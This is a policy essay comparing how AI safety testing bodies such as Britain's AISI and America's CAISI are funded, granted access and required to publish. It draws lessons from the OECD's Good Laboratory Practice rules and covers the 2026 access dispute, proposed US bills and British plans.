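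### The OECD's rules for chemical tests

Chemical companies pay for the safety tests of their own products, so others have reason to doubt the results. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had invented some of its data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed a system that lets governments use company-funded tests anyway.

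Its test guidelines describe how to run each kind of test, including the species, the number of animals, the doses and what to measure. Its rules on Good Laboratory Practice require the laboratory to write a plan before the study begins, put one named person in charge, have staff from outside the study check the work, and archive the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. Governments inspect the laboratories.

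A 1981 agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data requires member governments to accept tests that laboratories in other member countries ran under these rules. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined. The agreement covers only data, so two governments can accept the same study and still disagree about whether to allow the chemical.

In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and companies a net €309 million or more a year, mostly by avoiding repeat tests. The figure is the OECD's own and depends on an assumption about how many tests countries would otherwise have required again, but the saving is probably large even if that assumption is too high. The system also spares laboratory animals.

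The best-known criticism is that a carefully recorded study can still be too insensitive to detect harm. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009) that regulators had confused careful records with good science. Their example was bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. American and European regulators had given much more weight to two industry-funded studies that followed the rules and found no harm at low doses than to a large number of government-funded university studies, many of which did find effects. Myers and colleagues objected that one of the two industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, and that both relied on outdated measures of harm.

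Rochelle Tyl, who had led both industry-funded studies, argued in a reply later that year that university studies are designed to explore, not to set safety limits. Many used few animals or a single dose, or injected the chemical although people mostly swallow it. Other laboratories could not always reproduce the results. Guideline studies use more animals, several doses and a realistic route of exposure.

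Both sides had reasonable arguments. A joint American project called CLARITY-BPA tried to settle the dispute over bisphenol A by having government and university scientists study animals from the same experiment. In 2018 the FDA's scientists concluded that the chemical had minimal effects, while several university teams reported effects even at the lowest dose. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake for the chemical by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on the immune systems of mice. Some other regulators disagreed.

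AI testers could easily repeat the mistake that Myers and colleagues described. If every government had agreed to cap cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, their results would have matched closely, but all would have understated what the models could do. OECD guidelines also take years to agree on and revise, whereas a benchmark can become too easy for new models within months. The rules on plans, records and inspections should therefore transfer to AI much better than the detailed test guidelines.

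Mutual acceptance also has a drawback. An agreement to test each model only once would save developers time, but it would remove the kind of check that exposed Singapore's scoring fault in 2024.

### How the AI testing bodies compare

| | Who pays | Who picks the questions | Who can compel access | Who must publish | Who keeps the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | The EPA and carmakers | HEI's research committee | Nobody | HEI | Mostly the researchers |
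| OECD system | The chemical's maker | Regulators, through the guidelines | Regulators, who can refuse approval | Nobody, under the OECD's rules | The laboratory, with reports going to regulators |
| AISI | British taxpayers | AISI and ministers | Nobody | Nobody | AISI |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | The administration | Nobody, under its voluntary agreements | CAISI, for Chinese models | CAISI and partner agencies |
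| Hired evaluators | The client | Usually the client | Nobody | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

AISI's weak points are access and publication. It has published a lot, but a new minister could tell it to stop publishing, just as in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports.

CAISI is less independent than the table suggests. It belongs to a standards agency with a long record of neutral measurement, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had also been asked to answer informally to a White House office. An administration that is promoting American AI abroad has an interest in which results CAISI publishes.

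The American government can also apply pressure that the voluntary agreements don't mention. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend networks and run infrastructure. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". A company that has seen a rival have to take its models offline will think carefully before refusing CAISI a test.

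That power serves officials but doesn't give the public any results. Outsiders can request records under freedom of information law, but the administration withheld key documents about its testing framework even after a lawsuit.

Whether a hired evaluator can report its results depends mostly on its contract. RAND published the trial of AI-assisted hacking that AISI had paid for, so a government can commission work and still let the contractor report it. An evaluator hired by a developer is in a weaker position, because the developer can hire a different one.

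The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose their own. It overstates the problem when it says today's safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by evaluators they select, because AISI and CAISI don't fit either description. But the proposal addresses the same conflict of interest that HEI did. Accreditation and independent funding wouldn't produce an archive by themselves, so the clearinghouse would also have to require evaluators to deposit their results in order to be paid.

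### Britain loses access, September 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said only certain American organisations could use the model and it was working with the US government to widen access.

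On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Stan reports that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took it to cover that week's launches.

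A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and every extra organisation with a copy or access is another place from which it could leak. But the request had no announced time limit, and AISI is one of the bodies best able to find weaknesses in a model before launch. A fixed head start of, say, one week would have met most of the American concern and disadvantaged Britain much less.

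Access returned on 11 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the decision to restore access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times described the decision as a softer stance on international safety work.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the press reports of the request and of its reversal. Kelly's first report is dated 9 September, so AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, at least 32 days.

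### What a gap does to a data series

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon grows by about 17% in 32 days, which is well within the error of AISI's measurements. A gap of this length therefore hardly affects a trend if no important models launch during it, but there were four launches during this one.

The White House wanted to review new frontier models, so the missing models were also the ones needed to measure the trend in what the best models can do. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour in January, two hours in May and four hours in September. If testers never see the May model, their chart goes from one hour to four. The average growth rate is still correct, but they can't tell whether progress was steady or came in a sudden jump, which is the question AISI couldn't answer after Mythos Preview.

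AISI can fill some gaps later by testing a model on general sale as an ordinary customer, though the safeguards will be on and the company may have updated the model since launch. AISI couldn't do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to organisations in the United States.

A gap does more damage if the tests change during it, as AISI's cyber tests did after its July incident. The American request concerned only new models, so AISI could still use an older model to connect the old results with the new ones. If companies had also withdrawn the older models, the break in the series might have been permanent.

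AI testers have an advantage over people who measure air pollution, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and supply it later, whereas nobody can go back and measure the air on a day when the monitor was broken. Access agreements could require developers to keep a frozen copy of each new model and hand it over once a dispute ends. The result would come too late to inform the decision about release, but it would fill the gap in the series.

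### The bills before Congress

The three American bills would all make it harder for a developer to refuse a test. They differ mostly in who would run it.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models come into wide use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before public release, and models would have to meet government safety standards.

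Evaluators working inside AI companies would add knowledge that pre-release testing can't. Developers may use a powerful model for their own research for months before selling it, and they may never sell it at all. The evaluators would see these models, including the ones that companies abandon.

Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At AISI's estimated rate, the time horizon for cyber tasks would grow about 14-fold over that period.

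The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and, like the MONITOR Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. That could bring in more expertise than a government can hire, but it would also spread the records across several private organisations, each with its own software, formats and reasons to keep its methods from competitors. An archive would therefore matter more under these two bills than under SAFE.

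In the public descriptions, none of the three has a stated duty to publish test results or keep a common archive. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers. Transparency from developers is useful, but it is not the same as the government's own testers publishing their results. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on testing, standards, liability and the power to block releases, but don't mention publication or an archive.

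The omission could matter a great deal because legal access, while removing one of the main excuses for secrecy, could also make publication harder. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices will learn a lot of this information, and their lawyers will probably advise them not to publish unless the new law specifies which results they may release.

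Congress could still add such a provision. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments on the text. Campaigners have already asked for something close to it. In a 16 September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked the Senate for evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". They didn't define "transparent", so a developer could reasonably claim that a one-page summary qualifies.

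Opposition comes from several directions. According to Butcher, President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and in the autumn he presided over the signing of a voluntary accord. His position may be changing, since his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

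### Britain's plans

British ministers have responded to the September dispute with money, diplomacy and a cyber security bill, but they have not given AISI a right to test models. AISI would need new legislation to demand a model from a company. Such a law might not have helped much in September, because an American company given contradictory instructions by the British and American governments would probably have followed the American ones.

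The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten Britain's cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan planned amendments on reporting AI-related breaches of critical infrastructure. These reporting duties would fall on the organisations attacked, whereas the EU's and California's AI laws place reporting duties on developers. Reports that named the model an attacker had used, where known, would help analysts compare test scores with real harm. The duties wouldn't require anyone to test a model or publish a test.

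On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and governments and the public would learn what those risks are. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It also describes £500 million of new money, to be shared between frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The standards are the most promising part for general knowledge because they could specify which records a tester must keep, though the government has not said whether they will.

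Burnham also had AISI publish its briefing letter to him. In it, AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This openness was welcome, but the public saw the letter because the prime minister asked AISI to publish it, whereas HEI doesn't need a sponsor's permission to publish.

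### Should AISI do more than test new models?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has relied too much on early access to models. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but argue that it can no longer count on getting models before release. They want it to help build a British industry of independent evaluators. AISI could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard, and help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies laboratories, could then certify firms that meet those requirements.

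They also want AISI to take on longer research projects with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. One candidate is verification, which would let one party check another's claims about its AI without relying on trust. Another is a way to identify AI agents and trace what they have done.

This plan has much in its favour. AISI's findings on token budgets and political persuasion have lasted better than most of its results on single models, and neither depended on seeing a new model first. No foreign government can easily take Inspect away. If certified firms all used the same software and kept the same logs, other people could combine their results.

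Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that AISI could overstretch its technical staff, and that ministers would have to widen its remit for it to help build an industry. That role would also create a conflict of interest, because an institute that promotes British testing firms might be slow to point out that one of them had done a bad test. HEI dealt with a similar problem by keeping the scientists who choose studies apart from those who review them.

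A larger drawback is that AISI might give up its tests of unreleased models with the safeguards off, which British universities couldn't replace. If AISI moved most of its staff to other work, Britain would be choosing to create the same gap that the US government imposed in September. The argument better supports taking precautions. AISI could keep a core team and a fixed set of tests ready for new models, and give the rest of its staff work that can continue when a model doesn't arrive.

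The plan doesn't explicitly require publishing or archiving, but certification is a practical way to add such a requirement. Under Good Laboratory Practice, a chemical laboratory that doesn't keep its raw data fails its inspection, and regulators may refuse its studies. The UK Accreditation Service could likewise refuse to certify an AI tester that doesn't store its protocols and transcripts, or that signs contracts forbidding it to show them to an inspector.
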